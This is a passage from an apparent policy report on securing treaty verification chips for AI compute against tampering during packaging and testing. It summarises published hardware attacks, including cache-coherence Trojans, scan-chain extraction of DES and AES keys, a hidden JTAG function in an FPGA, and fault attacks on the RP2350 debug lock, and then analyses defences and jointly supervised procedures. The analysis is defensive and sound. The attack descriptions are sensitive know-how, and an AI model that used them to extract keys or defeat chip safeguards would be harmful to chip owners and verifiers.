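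An attacker's gain from modifying the interposer depends on where the verification function is. A verification chiplet that monitors an accelerator's traffic through the interposer receives only what the interposer delivers, so a modified interposer could send it harmless traffic while the accelerator does something else. The dies above and the epoxy around them hide the change, and Halder and Ray warn that inspection after assembly may miss it. However, foundries make interposers from masks, so an alteration would normally affect every interposer made from the same set. Destructively inspecting a few samples is therefore a better check for altered interposers than for swapped dies, unless the foundry has run a separate set of wafers for one customer.

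*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes how a programmable chiplet can detect tampering by sensing changes in the electrical impedance of its surroundings. The method detected an inserted Trojan and a tampered interposer. The researchers had arranged the tampering themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether the method would catch an attacker who knows about the sensor and designs around it.

### A malicious chiplet beside honest ones

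A die that the package design calls for can also be malicious. Its supplier might have built in a hardware Trojan, or the assembler might have put it in place of an honest supplier's die. In *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems*, Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2022) worked out how much damage such a die could do to data it is not authorized to access.

The attack exploits cache coherence. Processor cores keep local copies of data from main memory, and the coherence protocol keeps the copies consistent. Before changing a piece of data, a core requests ownership from a central directory. The directory signals the other cores to discard their copies, waits for them to confirm, and then treats the requesting core as the owner. Later the owner writes the new value back to memory. Software usually cannot access another program's memory, but the coherence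 protocol does not check those permissions and relies on every core to follow its rules.

The Trojan sits in one core, between the network and that core's own record of what it holds. When a particular memory address comes up, the Trojan requests ownership of it, and the directory grants the request because it is valid. The Trojan hides the directory's replies from its own core, collects the confirmations and requests to write the data back. Once the directory accepts, the Trojan sends a false value, which is stored in memory. Each message is legal under the protocol, and neither the victim's program nor any security software can detect the change. Earlier attacks on on-chip networks required the Trojan to be on the path between the victim and its memory, but this one does not.

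Chacon and colleagues tested this in the gem5 software simulator, with a 64-core processor made of eight chiplets. The victim program filled an array with zeros and ones and read it back. With the Trojan active, the first entry came back as 5. This shows that the Trojan's logic works in simulation, but the test did not involve building it into a real chip or hiding it from a factory test.

An attacker could use the same method against a verification chip to rewrite a log after the accelerator records it and before the chip reads and signs it, but only if the log sat in memory that the malicious chiplet shares. This Trojan could not reach a verification chiplet with its own private memory, although a neighbouring chiplet might still eavesdrop on it. Vashistha and colleagues say that a malicious die in the same package can pick up electromagnetic, thermal and power signals from adjacent dies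 with orders of magnitude better sensitivity and spatial resolution.

A Trojan added by a supplier would be in every copy of the die, while an assembler can target individual packages. In both cases, the evidence is inside a die that looks as if it belongs in the package. Checking a die's identity is not enough to rule out a Trojan. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) states that its scheme for authenticating chiplets does not detect Trojans inside them.

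Chacon and colleagues suggest having a trustworthy facility make the interposer, with circuits that watch the traffic and block forged messages. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) cites both the simulated Trojan and an earlier proposal for an interposer of this kind. Vashistha and colleagues note that an untrusted foundry or assembler could compromise this protection too. For a treaty, the idea mostly shifts the argument to who makes the interposer.

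Most research on chiplets analyses attacks without demonstrating them. The 2025 paper by Halder and Ray describes threats and possible defences but does not demonstrate an attack. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) reports that earlier studies of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical signals such as power use, also mainly covered threat analysis, probing or defence. The evidence from fabrication is stronger. For *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021), Perez and Pagliarini had a chip made with Trojans in four cryptographic circuits. Each Trojan leaked its circuit's key through the chip's power consumption. The attack worked on every sample they tested, and they estimate that inserting the Trojans takes little more than an hour. But they assumed an attacker inside the foundry with access to the layout, which an assembly plant does not normally have.

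### Simple packages and interposer packages

An accelerator's package gives an attacker more places to hide something than a small security chip's does, and more companies have the opportunity.

| | Small wire-bonded chip | Accelerator on an interposer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that make or join the parts | A foundry, a supplier of the base, and an assembly and test plant | A processor foundry, a memory maker, an interposer foundry, a substrate supplier and a packaging house, sometimes with a second contractor for part of the work |
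| Pieces of silicon | One | Dozens, including the dies inside the memory stacks |
| What the package hides | One die, one set of wires and the top of the base | Stacked dies, tiny solder bumps, interposer wiring, vertical connections through the silicon, larger bumps and the layers of the substrate |
| What an inspector can compare it with | One layout, which the designer can publish | Several layouts, which suppliers usually keep secret |

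Halder and Ray's example of a multi-chiplet supply chain involves ten organisations before the package reaches a distributor: four chiplet designers, two vendors of ready-made circuit blocks, two chip foundries, an interposer foundry and an integrator. Vashistha and colleagues add that chiplet makers are reluctant to share layouts, so the company that combines the chiplets often has nothing trustworthy to compare them with. A treaty could require suppliers to open their files to inspectors, but memory and processor companies would then have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets to a rival state.

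From a packaging point of view, a stand-alone verification chip in a simple package is much the better choice, because simple packaging makes the chip that signs the report easier to trust. However, the chip depends on signals from the accelerator's package, and a hidden die or modified interposer inside that package could alter them before they leave, so the treaty would still need a way to check those signals.

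### No confirmed case from an assembly plant

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state planting an implant in chips at an assembly plant. The closest Sisejkovic and colleagues come to a battlefield example is a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an airstrike, and it is speculation that a Trojan caused the failure.

In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards from the American company Supermicro, and that the servers had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and US and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Nobody has publicly shown one of the chips.

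Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe American intelligence staff intercepting network hardware in transit, installing implants and sending it on to the customer. Tampering with finished equipment differs from bribing or commanding a packaging plant, but the example shows that at least one government thought physical access to someone else's hardware was worth the effort.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Sisejkovic and colleagues ask whether a company that found an infected chip would announce it, given the harm to its business. An intelligence service that found one might also prefer to keep quiet and study it.

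## Test circuits as a way into a finished chip

An assembly plant can also compromise a chip without adding anything to it, through the test circuits it uses at final test. If these circuits still work when the chip ships, anyone who reaches them may be able to read the chip's secrets or change what it reports.

### How a tester gets inside

Even a small security chip has thousands of flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit from one clock tick to the next, but only a few dozen pins. A tester limited to the chip's normal inputs and outputs might never notice a fault in a single flip-flop or the logic that feeds it.

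Suppose a chip has eight flip-flops, which form a counter that goes up by one at each tick, from 0 to 255. The top bit first changes when the count goes from 127 to 128, so a tester who starts from zero must wait 128 ticks to see whether that bit works. With a 64-bit counter running at a billion ticks a second, the wait would be almost three centuries.

A scan chain avoids the wait by putting a switch in front of each flip-flop. In normal mode, the flip-flop takes its next value from the counter's logic. In test mode, it takes the value of its neighbour, so the eight flip-flops become one long shift register with a way in at one end and a way out at the other. The test then goes like this:

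1. In test mode, the tester feeds in 01111111 (127 in binary), one bit per tick, for eight ticks.
2. The tester switches to normal mode for one tick, and the logic adds one.
3. Back in test mode, the tester reads out eight bits in eight ticks. A good chip gives 10000000, or 128. A chip whose top bit is stuck at zero gives 00000000.

This takes 17 ticks, and the tester can feed in the next pattern while reading out the last result. Real chips use the same method with much longer chains. Scan chains were already common by 2004. *Scan design called portal for hackers* (Goering, 2004) cites a survey in which 82% of designers of custom chips had put them in their latest design.

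A tester usually reaches the scan chain from outside the package through the JTAG port, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which designed it. The port needs only four or five pins. The tester first shifts a short instruction code into the chip. This selects which internal register sits between the data-in and data-out pins, and the tester then shifts data through that register. One instruction might select the chip's identity number, another a scan chain, and another the debug controls, which can halt the processor and read its memory. Makers can add private instructions for their own factories, often undocumented.

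### What this does to secrets and to honest reports

If the eight flip-flops held part of a secret key, anyone who put the chip in test mode could read it out in eight ticks. *Secure Scan* (Yang, Wu and Karri, 2005) describes how hackers did this to several models of satellite television receiver. They read the decryption keys through the JTAG port and watched channels they had not paid for.

Writing data into a verification chip is just as dangerous as reading data out. If a counter on the chip records how much computing an accelerator has done, someone could use test mode to shift in a smaller number, then switch back to normal mode and let the chip sign it. The signature would be genuine, and the key would never have left the chip. Writing therefore mainly threatens the verifier, while reading mainly threatens the prover.

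Erik Jan Marinissen, then a scientist at Philips, told Goering that good testing needs full control and full visibility of a chip's internal state, and that these needs are "in complete contradiction to security requirements". Pearce (2026), in *COMP6420 2026T1 Week3 Scan Attacks*, makes the same point to students by listing what cryptography forbids, including any access to half-encrypted data.

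Half-encrypted data in the scan chain can expose the key even when the key itself is left out of the chain. Yang, Wu and Karri (2004), in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Dedicated Hardware Implementations*, attacked DES, an older standard cipher, on a chip that kept its key in secure memory. They assumed the attacker had the chip's general timing diagrams but not the layout of the chain. The attacker first feeds in chosen data to learn which bits of the chain belong to the cipher, then needs three more inputs to work out the key. Goering reports that the whole attack took about 42,000 clock cycles in a software simulation. At a million cycles a second, that is about a twentieth of a second.

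The same team's later attack on AES, the cipher that replaced DES, shows why the method works. AES scrambles 16 bytes of data in ten rounds, mixing in more key material each time. An outsider normally sees only the data before the first round and after the last, but an attacker with scan access can stop the chip after one round and read the intermediate result. Changing one input byte affects only 32 of that result's 128 bits, so the attacker can find where those bits sit in the scan chain by comparing a few readings.

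The attacker then feeds in pairs of bytes that differ only in their last bit, such as 40 and 41, and counts how many bits of the two results differ. The key material added at the end of the round affects both results equally, so it cancels out. The count falls between 7 and 25, and four counts (9, 12, 23 and 24) can each come from only one pair of values. If 40 and 41 give a count of 9, they must have become 226 and 227 when the chip mixed in the key. The chip mixes in the key with a bitwise exclusive-or, which the attacker can reverse to learn that the key byte is 202 or 203. Doing this for all 16 bytes leaves 65,536 possible keys, which a computer can try in a moment.

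Yang and colleagues report that the attack needs 544 inputs on average. They seem to count each pair of inputs as one, so the number may be closer to a thousand, which is still very little work. They accept that the attack would be harder on a large chip where other circuits share the chain, but think statistical analysis would still recover the key.

To block scan attacks that need both normal and test mode, designers have tried resetting the chip whenever it switches between the two. But *Novel Test-Mode-Only Scan Attack and Countermeasure for Compression-Based Scan Architectures* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2015) presents an attack that uses only test mode, on chips that compress their scan data.

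Marinissen's objection to the DES paper was that an outsider could not find out which pins of a modern security chip control the scan chain or how to operate it. That is fair for a thief with a stolen bank card, but the plant that does final test has the pin list and the test program because it needs them for the work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) accordingly treat companies in the supply chain as possible scan attackers in *Secure Scan and Test Using Obfuscation Throughout Supply Chain*.

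### A hidden factory function in a military chip

Makers sometimes leave a test function in the finished product and protect it with a key. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reports one in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold for military and industrial use. The buyer of an FPGA configures its circuit after purchase, and Actel advertised that nobody could read the ProASIC3's configuration back out through JTAG or by any other method.

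The researchers learned the ordinary JTAG instructions from files that Actel's design software produces. They then tried the other possible instructions and measured the length of the register each selected. An unused instruction selects a register one bit long, so any other length suggested a hidden function. They also recorded the chip's power consumption while it carried out each instruction. One function required a 128-bit key and had strong protection against attempts to deduce the key from the chip's power consumption. The researchers estimated that extracting the key with standard equipment would take about 2,000 years, but they did it in about a day with a more sensitive method of their own.

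The key let them read the configuration that Actel had described as unreadable and rewrite memory that the factory had locked. They found the same function in Actel's other products of this type and argued that it was deliberate, citing traces of it in the company's design software.

An early draft leaked in May 2012, and blogs took it as evidence that Chinese manufacturers had put a backdoor in American chips. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever having made that claim and reports that Microsemi reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. This fits the researchers' evidence that the function was deliberate, although it gives a more ordinary motive than the word "backdoor" suggests. The researchers did not show that anyone else had used it. Skorobogatov was promoting a patented technique and asking for funding,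 which may explain some of the more alarming language, but the technical steps are specific enough for another laboratory to check.

Skorobogatov says protective measures can only make attacks on existing chips slower and more expensive, because the fault is in the silicon. Publishing a treaty chip's design would make a hidden instruction easier to spot. Inspectors could also run the same search on finished samples, trying every instruction and comparing the register lengths with the design. However, they could miss a function that responds only after a secret sequence of instructions.

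### When the debug lock fails with its fuses intact

A designer can avoid the problem of a test key by permanently disabling test and debug access, usually by setting bits in fuses or other one-time-programmable memory. In August 2024 the British company Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor with its own memory) that can disable debugging in this way. The company offered $10,000, later $20,000, to anyone who could read a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winners in January 2025, along with a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm the company had hired. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

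Aedan Cullen's attack bears most directly on test access. When the RP2350 starts up, a circuit reads the security settings from the one-time memory. The circuit also reads a known pattern, 0x333333, and checks the result to detect tampering with the power supply. But if the memory loses power, it keeps returning the last value it read. Cullen cut the memory's power just after the circuit read the known pattern, so the circuit read 0x333333 in place of the settings. The bit that disables debugging is zero in that pattern, so the chip started with debugging allowed, and Cullen could then easily read the secret.

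The fuses remained set correctly throughout. An inspector who checked them at the factory would have found the debug port disabled, but anyone who knew when to cut the power could still have opened it. To trust that a plant has closed test access, a treaty partner therefore needs to trust both the fuse settings and the circuit that reads them.

Two other winners got the chip to run their own code. Marius Muench used a brief drop in voltage to make it skip an instruction while restarting, and Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and disturbed the signature check with a laser pulse. Hextree used an electromagnetic pulse to stop the chip from locking part of its memory. The security firm IOActive read the memory with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool for examining and cutting circuits. IOActive could see only whether at least one of each pair of neighbouring bits was a one. Designers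 can hide data from this method by storing each bit as 01 or 10, which look the same to it, but IOActive thinks attackers might learn to tell the two apart. It also believes the technique would work on all memories of this type, but had not yet tried others.

These results come from a chip that costs about a dollar, and a purpose-built security chip should be harder to break. Still, a verification chip would spend years in the prover's data centre, where a government could attack it with far better equipment than the contestants had. After the contest, Raspberry Pi concluded that its defences against voltage attacks were weaker, and laser attacks cheaper, than it had thought. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacks and suggests defences.

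Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes a revised chip that the company released in July 2025. The revision fixes the flaws that Cullen, Muench, Courdesses and Hextree found, but its memory is still vulnerable to IOActive's method. The fixes required new wiring layers, so chips already sold keep the flaws that only new silicon can fix. If a treaty chip needed a similar repair, the parties would have to make, check and install a replacement.

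Raspberry Pi's defences have held up better in a second contest, which offered $20,000 for a practical way to extract the key from its hardened version of AES by measuring signals such as power use. Nobody had won after almost six months, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), so the company made the task easier by switching off one of the protections. This result is encouraging, but a state could spend much more than $20,000 on an attack, and the contest tests the cipher rather than the debug lock.

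### Closing the test circuits

The simplest ways to close a scan chain are to leave its pads unconnected during packaging or to blow a fuse that cuts it off. Yang and colleagues object that this also stops engineers from diagnosing faults in the field. Ramesh Karri, one of those colleagues, told Goering that an attacker can still reach an unconnected chain by breaking the package open. A treaty that relied on unconnected pads would also have to trust the assembly plant, which decides where the wires go.

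OpenTitan's chip handles the problem with a series of life-cycle states. Each state determines which functions work, and the hardware allows only certain moves between states. The chip records its manufacturing state in one-time memory, so it cannot go back. OpenTitan lists these main states:

| State | What works | Where the chip can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Only the controller that manages the states | Test-unlocked, with a token common to all chips |
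| Test-locked | Only the state controller | Test-unlocked, development or production, with a token |
| Test-unlocked | Scan, debug, direct memory access and the processor | Test-locked; development or production, with a token; return |
| Development | Debug and the processor | Return, with a token unique to the chip |
| Production | The processor | Return, with a token unique to the chip |
| Production-end | The processor | None of the other working states |
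| Return | Everything that works in test-unlocked | None of the other working states |
| Scrap | Only a port for reading the state | Nowhere |

The chip can move to the scrap state from any other state. OpenTitan's *Testplan* adds that after the first unlock, the tester waits for the chip to confirm and then resets it.

The hardware blocks the storage of root secrets while the test circuits are open, so a dishonest tester with full scan access finds none to steal. The chip also uses its current state to calculate its keys, so if the maker later moves a production chip to the return state to diagnose a fault, the chip can no longer produce the keys it used in production. The move also erases the owner's data. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* adds that the chip shuts down its functions after every attempt to change state, even a failed one, until it restarts.

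These rules would not help if an attacker could fool the circuit that reads the state, as Cullen did with the RP2350's settings. To guard against this, OpenTitan treats any unrecognised pattern in the memory as invalid and disables the chip. A fault that scrambles the pattern should therefore not open the chip, though an attacker who could make the memory return a valid test pattern might still get in.

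Designers disagree about whether a finished chip should have a temporary way back into debug mode. With authenticated debug, the port stays in place but opens only for someone who can answer a cryptographic challenge. Caliptra, a CHIPS Alliance design, provides this kind of unlock for production chips. OpenTitan leaves it out because the chip would have to limit each session by time and by restarts, and check a fresh signed response every time. Its engineers also worry that an outsider with debug access could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. For a verification chip, OpenTitan's choice seems better, because whoever held the signing key for debug sessions could change the chip's reports, and the two sides would be unlikely to agree on who should hold it.

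Yang and colleagues propose a different approach, called secure scan. The chip has a second register, the mirror key register, which holds a dummy key in place of the real one during testing. Testers can shift anything into it and read everything out, so they can check the whole cipher circuit without the real key. When the chip enters secure mode, it loads the real key and disables the scan chain. It can return to test mode only after being powered off, which clears the registers.

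Secure scan protects the key, but the version Yang and colleagues describe may not stop the chip from signing a false report. The chip can go from test mode to secure mode at any time, so someone could shift in a false count, switch to secure mode and have the chip sign it with the real key. Forcing a restart in that direction too, as OpenTitan does, should prevent this. The control signals are another weak point. UNSW's *Week 3*, lecture notes from an Australian university, warns that a physical attack could target them, and treats every defence as a way to make attacks harder.

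With built-in self-test, the chip generates its own test patterns, checks the results and reports whether it passed, so an outside tester doesn't need to see its internal state. Karri prefers it to scan, but Rohit Kapur, of the chip-design software company Synopsys, called it low quality because it uses random patterns and takes longer. Yang and colleagues also find that it catches fewer faults and needs more circuitry. The more basic problem for a treaty inspector is that a substitute die can report a pass without running any test.

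A chip can also scramble the data in its scan chain so that only a tester with the right key can read it. Yang and colleagues found that statistical analysis could defeat one such scheme. Wang and colleagues later designed a scheme that changes the scrambling as it runs, and argue that it resists every existing scan attack that leaves the chip intact. Scrambling also makes security depend on the key, which somebody at the plant must be able to use to test the chips.

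Test circuits can become part of the defence. Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, extend the standard test circuitry around each block of a chip so that a small security processor can check identities and control how the blocks start up. Their threat analysis includes a malicious test facility that steals identities and cryptographic secrets. The added circuitry is small, but some of the chip's test access must keep working, so nobody could cut off all of it after final test.

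The security profile that smart-card evaluators usually use, BSI-CC-PP-0084, lists "abuse of functionality" as a threat. In this threat, an attacker uses functions meant only for the period before delivery, such as test features, to reach data or weaken the chip's protections. The maker must make those functions unavailable after delivery or limit what they can do. The profile counts this threat only from delivery onward, so if the maker delivers chips after packaging, the packaging plant may handle them with test functions still open, and the evaluation relies on the plant's security to prevent misuse.

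### The power of the test house

The company that runs final test may also write the chip's permanent settings. In the process CHIPS Alliance describes for Caliptra, the tester writes the tokens that control later changes of state and the fingerprints of the keys that determine whose software the chip accepts. A dishonest tester who wrote a different fingerprint could make a genuine die run someone else's software. The factory's signing server would need to check these settings before issuing a certificate, and a remote verifier would need to see them in every signed report.

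A test house that loads secret keys into a chip can also keep copies of them. For this reason, *ZTEE*, by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, rules out any process in which someone generates a key outside the chip and then writes it in. Anyone with a copy can produce valid reports on an ordinary computer. Copying a key leaves no physical trace, so inspectors cannot detect it by examining the chip. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

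Flashbots prefers to have the chip generate its own key, as in OpenTitan's second method, but ideally only after it reaches its operator, so that nobody who handled it earlier could have taken the key. The operator of a treaty chip is the prover, so someone must still certify that the new key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a substitute that the prover installed before generating the key. A key that depends on the chip's own package might help link the key to the genuine chip. Flashbots also suggests sampling the output of the chip's source of randomness to check that it looks random. That would catch a broken source but not one rigged to use a secret formula, because its output would look just as random.

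The test house also decides which chips pass, so it could reject good parts and keep them. A rejected OpenTitan chip that is still in the test-unlocked state has its scan chains, debug port and memory open. It would hold no root secrets, but it would be ideal for practising attacks. Moving it to the scrap state would disable it permanently, but the test house, which might want to keep the chip, would have to send the command. Each chip has an identity number in its fuses, and OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* specifies the format. This number would at least let an observer match rejects against a list, but the observer would have to see the physical parts because log entries are easy to invent.

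### Inspectors want the access that security closes

A working test port would be useful to treaty inspectors. With scan access, they could put a chip into any state that the published design allows, run it for one clock cycle and compare the result with a simulation. A substitute die with simpler circuits would have trouble matching the simulation across thousands of such tests. Inspectors could also repeat the tests on chips already in service to help detect a swap after delivery.

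But a port that lets an inspector do this also lets the prover read or change the chip's contents whenever the inspector is away. Scan testing also examines only the flip-flops in the chain, so it could miss a Trojan with its own separate flip-flops or an added die that does nothing during the test. Keeping a port open for the chip's whole life is a large risk to take for a check that a capable state might evade.

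OpenTitan's return state offers a partial compromise. Inspectors could pick a few chips at random from the prover's data centre and move them to the return state, where scan and debug work again. The chips would lose their production keys and the owner's data, so the inspection would not expose what the chips had protected, but they could never go back into service. Because each chip has its own token, the two sides could split it so that neither could reopen a chip alone.

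A chip in the production-end state can never move to the return state. This gives the prover the strongest assurance that nobody will reopen the chip, but unless inspectors examine the silicon itself, they must rely on what they saw before the plant closed the test circuits.

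## The case for joint supervision of final test and sealing

Supporters of joint supervision want both sides to be present for everything that happens to a chip until its test circuits are permanently disabled. Suppose a plant in a third country packages verification chips for two rival blocs. Neither bloc trusts the owner, but each has its own inspectors and cameras at every step. The prover would have to get past the verifier's inspectors to substitute a die, and the verifier would have to get past the prover's to add a hidden chip that leaks data. The plant's own staff would have to fool both. Each side therefore needs to trust only its own people and instruments.

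Joint supervision also works with existing plants and machines. Aarne and Petrie, who propose it, think states could scale up a basic version of the whole oversight system relatively quickly and reach very high assurance with more time.

### The proposed oversight system

Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, an international body, the main member states separately, or both would oversee every plant involved in production. Cameras would run continuously, with perhaps one person from each major bloc on site at all times. The plants would restrict entry and check their staff for links to intelligence agencies. Some machines might be unable to make a different chip until a representative of the international body authorised the change. The plan has no separate rules for packaging, so these general ones apply.

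Someone other than the manufacturer would test each chip at a randomly chosen site. If an attacker controls one of four sites and eight altered chips leave the packaging plant, the chance that all eight reach the attacker's site is one in 65,536. For a single altered chip, which may be all a spy needs, the chance is one in four. Random assignment also means chips leave the building between sealing and final test, which gives an attacker another opportunity to swap them. Aarne and Petrie would ship them in tamper-evident packaging.

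Inspectors would then take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. They would feed these devices abnormal inputs, tamper with them to check that they disable themselves, and image some in detail. Each customer would receive a random mix of the untested devices, so a plant that had altered ten chips to help the prover could not be sure that any of them would reach the prover's data centres.

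To defeat these safeguards, an attacker would have to compromise the manufacturing equipment unnoticed, alter particular batches, rig the random assignment so that those batches reached a corrupt test site, and then avoid detection in the final sample. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a few chips, and that attackers would look for an easier route. Their view seems right for an outsider but less so for a government with authority over both the plant and one of the test sites.

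They also want the oversight procedures published. Secrecy would achieve little, because the main potential attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway. Authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to compromise production and earn rewards for succeeding.

The strictest tier of protection that Ilhan and colleagues propose would presumably cover a chip that signs treaty reports. They suggest that neutral third-party authorities do the verifying, and that plants share data in ways that protect privacy, since the industry is so secretive. For example, a plant could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's machine logs and later reveal only the parts relevant to a dispute. Plant owners would probably accept a neutral authority more easily than officials from two rival governments. But the governments would have to agree on which authority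 is neutral, which is as hard as agreeing on a neutral country to host the plant.

### Three attempts to share nuclear instruments

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They need a reading they can trust from a warhead component, while the country that owns the component needs to be sure the instrument reveals nothing else. The usual solution is an information barrier, a system that takes a full measurement, hides it, and shows only whether the object passed. Specialists call the owner's check of the instrument certification and the inspector's check authentication. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* defines authentication as assurance that a system's assembly and behaviour match its design and that it has no hidden features. A verifier would want the same assurance from a packaging plant.

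The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such an instrument from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The instrument would use lights to show whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes why authentication was difficult. If the IAEA supplied the instrument, the two governments would examine it using undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have to satisfy itself that they had not tampered with it. A government that rejected an instrument might not explain why or return it.

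Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, later asked how one party could authenticate equipment without making the others trust it less, according to VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. The project's working group agreed that the three parties would have to design, manufacture, test and repeatedly authenticate the equipment together. They never tried this, because the United States and Russia declared the project complete in 2002.

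American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA. The Russians built a prototype called AVNG at Sarov, from specifications the two countries had developed together, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes the three-day demonstration. The instrument was in a secure area and the Americans were in a conference room, connected by telephone. Russian staff filmed the measurements each morning, and the Americans watched the film in the afternoon. To check that the film was genuine, the Americans made unexpected requests by telephone, such as asking the staff to wave at the camera. They also handed over objects the staff could not have predicted, including an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's film. At one point they chose which plutonium sample the staff would measure next.

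The design also helped. One computer took the measurements, and another controlled what the observers could see. The measuring computer could not detect whether it was measuring a secret sample or an unclassified test sample, so it could not behave better during a test.

Thron and colleagues conclude that these measures increased the observers' confidence, but say that such methods generally cannot make it absolute. Luke (2010) concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design an instrument together, but that it takes a great deal of work. The project took much too long, partly because of staff turnover. Luke assumes that the host would provide the equipment even after joint development, because the host has to satisfy its own safety and security rules. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* treats equipment as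 coming from whichever party last had sole control of it. Under that rule, the AVNG was still a Russian instrument, and Mayhew notes that the IAEA would have had to authenticate it separately.

Britain and Norway began a similar collaboration in 2007. In 2009 they built a prototype information barrier in each country from the same agreed design, according to the UK government (2012). Hoibraten (2011) lists the design rules, which included keeping it as simple as possible and using cheap commercial parts. The instrument later measured real plutonium in Scotland. Even so, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still describes it as a research tool, and calls authenticating equipment and then keeping it under watch "elaborate and time-consuming".

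In a joint exercise in December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site under an imaginary treaty. The hosts, who had instructions to put security first, gave them no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether seals would work on the containers or whether anyone could divert material out of the building. Fire and explosives rules restricted them further, and they left with an incomplete picture. Inspectors at a packaging plant would face much the same problem if the owner withheld the package drawings or the program that controls the wire-bonding machine. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend agreeing detailed procedures well before any visit. They warn that the host would probably have to change its working processes, which may need approval from its regulators.

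MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that each side wants to be the last to inspect the instrument in private, but only one can be. They suggest making several copies from a joint design and having the host certify all of them. The monitoring side then picks one at random for the inspection and one or more to take home and examine in any way it likes. The remaining copies become spares under joint seal. Both sides test the chosen copy together before using it. When the host certifies the copies, it cannot predict which ones the monitoring side will take apart.

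Random selection suits chips better than radiation detectors in one respect, because chips are cheap and come in large numbers. But MacArthur and colleagues say that its practicalities "are not well understood" and that it can become cumbersome and expensive. They also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement. A treaty on AI computation would have to allow for a signatory that intends to cheat.

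Mayhew concludes from this history that technical work should continue even when there is no political interest, so that a method is ready when there is. Luke would rather each country did its own research first and joint design waited until governments had settled what the agreement covers. Some packaging work does not depend on a treaty's terms. Inspectors could practise watching an ordinary assembly line, and the final procedures could wait until the parties had agreed on a chip.

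### A witnessed batch of 1,000 packages

The following illustrative procedure combines published elements. The supervision and independent testing come from Aarne and Petrie, the selection of units from MacArthur and colleagues, and the order of testing, key generation and locking from OpenTitan. The joint random draw is a standard cryptographic technique, and the quantities are invented. The procedure assumes a small, wire-bonded chip and a plant that neither side owns.

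1. Sealed wafers arrive from the foundry, and inspectors from both sides check the seals. This protects only the journey. A side with influence over the foundry could have had altered wafers sealed there.
2. Both sides record the identity number and wafer position of every good die, then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that nobody can edit it later without the others noticing. Either side could still write a number from the list into the fuses of a substitute die.
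3. Plant staff cut, mount, wire and seal the dies while inspectors and cameras from both sides watch. The inspectors count dies in, packages out and rejects. Either side could bribe an operator to swap a die and hide the genuine one among the rejects, or could change the bonding program before the inspectors arrive.
4. Each package goes through two testers, one from each side, and the inspectors compare the results. A good enough substitute would pass both. Either side could also use its tester to change a chip's permanent settings, so the two sides read the settings again together.
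5. Staff number the packages from 0 to 999, and the two sides jointly draw 50 at random. Either side could try to influence the draw, or secretly renumber packages after it.
6. Each side takes 20 of the 50 to its own laboratory, and the other 10 go into joint storage in case of a dispute. Either side could alter a chip at home and accuse the other of doing it, or find a genuine weakness and keep it for its own use.
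7. The remaining 950 chips generate their own keys, and both sides sign each chip's certificate. A substitute that has got this far gets a valid certificate, and a rigged source of randomness still produces guessable keys.
8. Both sides send the command that closes test access, then try to get back in. A chip could report that its test circuits are closed and still respond to a secret sequence.
9. Each side attaches its own tag to every package. Either side could have altered the chip before this point, and the tags would then faithfully identify an altered chip.
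10. The chips go into a store with two locks, and each side holds one key. Whoever controls the building might have another way in. After delivery, the prover has the chips in its own data centres.

Neither side would accept the other's random numbers for the draw in step 5, so both contribute to it. Each side secretly chooses a number from 0 to 999 and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Then both reveal their numbers and add them. If the prover chose 613 and the verifier 742, the total is 1,355, and dropping the thousands gives package 355. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random and kept its number secret, and the fingerprints stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. Each fingerprint must also include a long random string, because otherwise a computer could try all thousand numbers and find the one that matches. A side that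 dislikes the likely result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a violation. The two sides repeat the process, skipping any package already chosen, until they have 50.

MacArthur and colleagues let the monitoring side choose the samples alone, since the host has already checked every copy itself. But the prover cannot see inside a sealed chip, so it needs samples too, and a verifier that chose alone could keep its own altered chips out of the prover's laboratory. The samples also have to be drawn after sealing, because an attacker at the plant who knew the numbers drawn in advance would put the altered chips in other packages.

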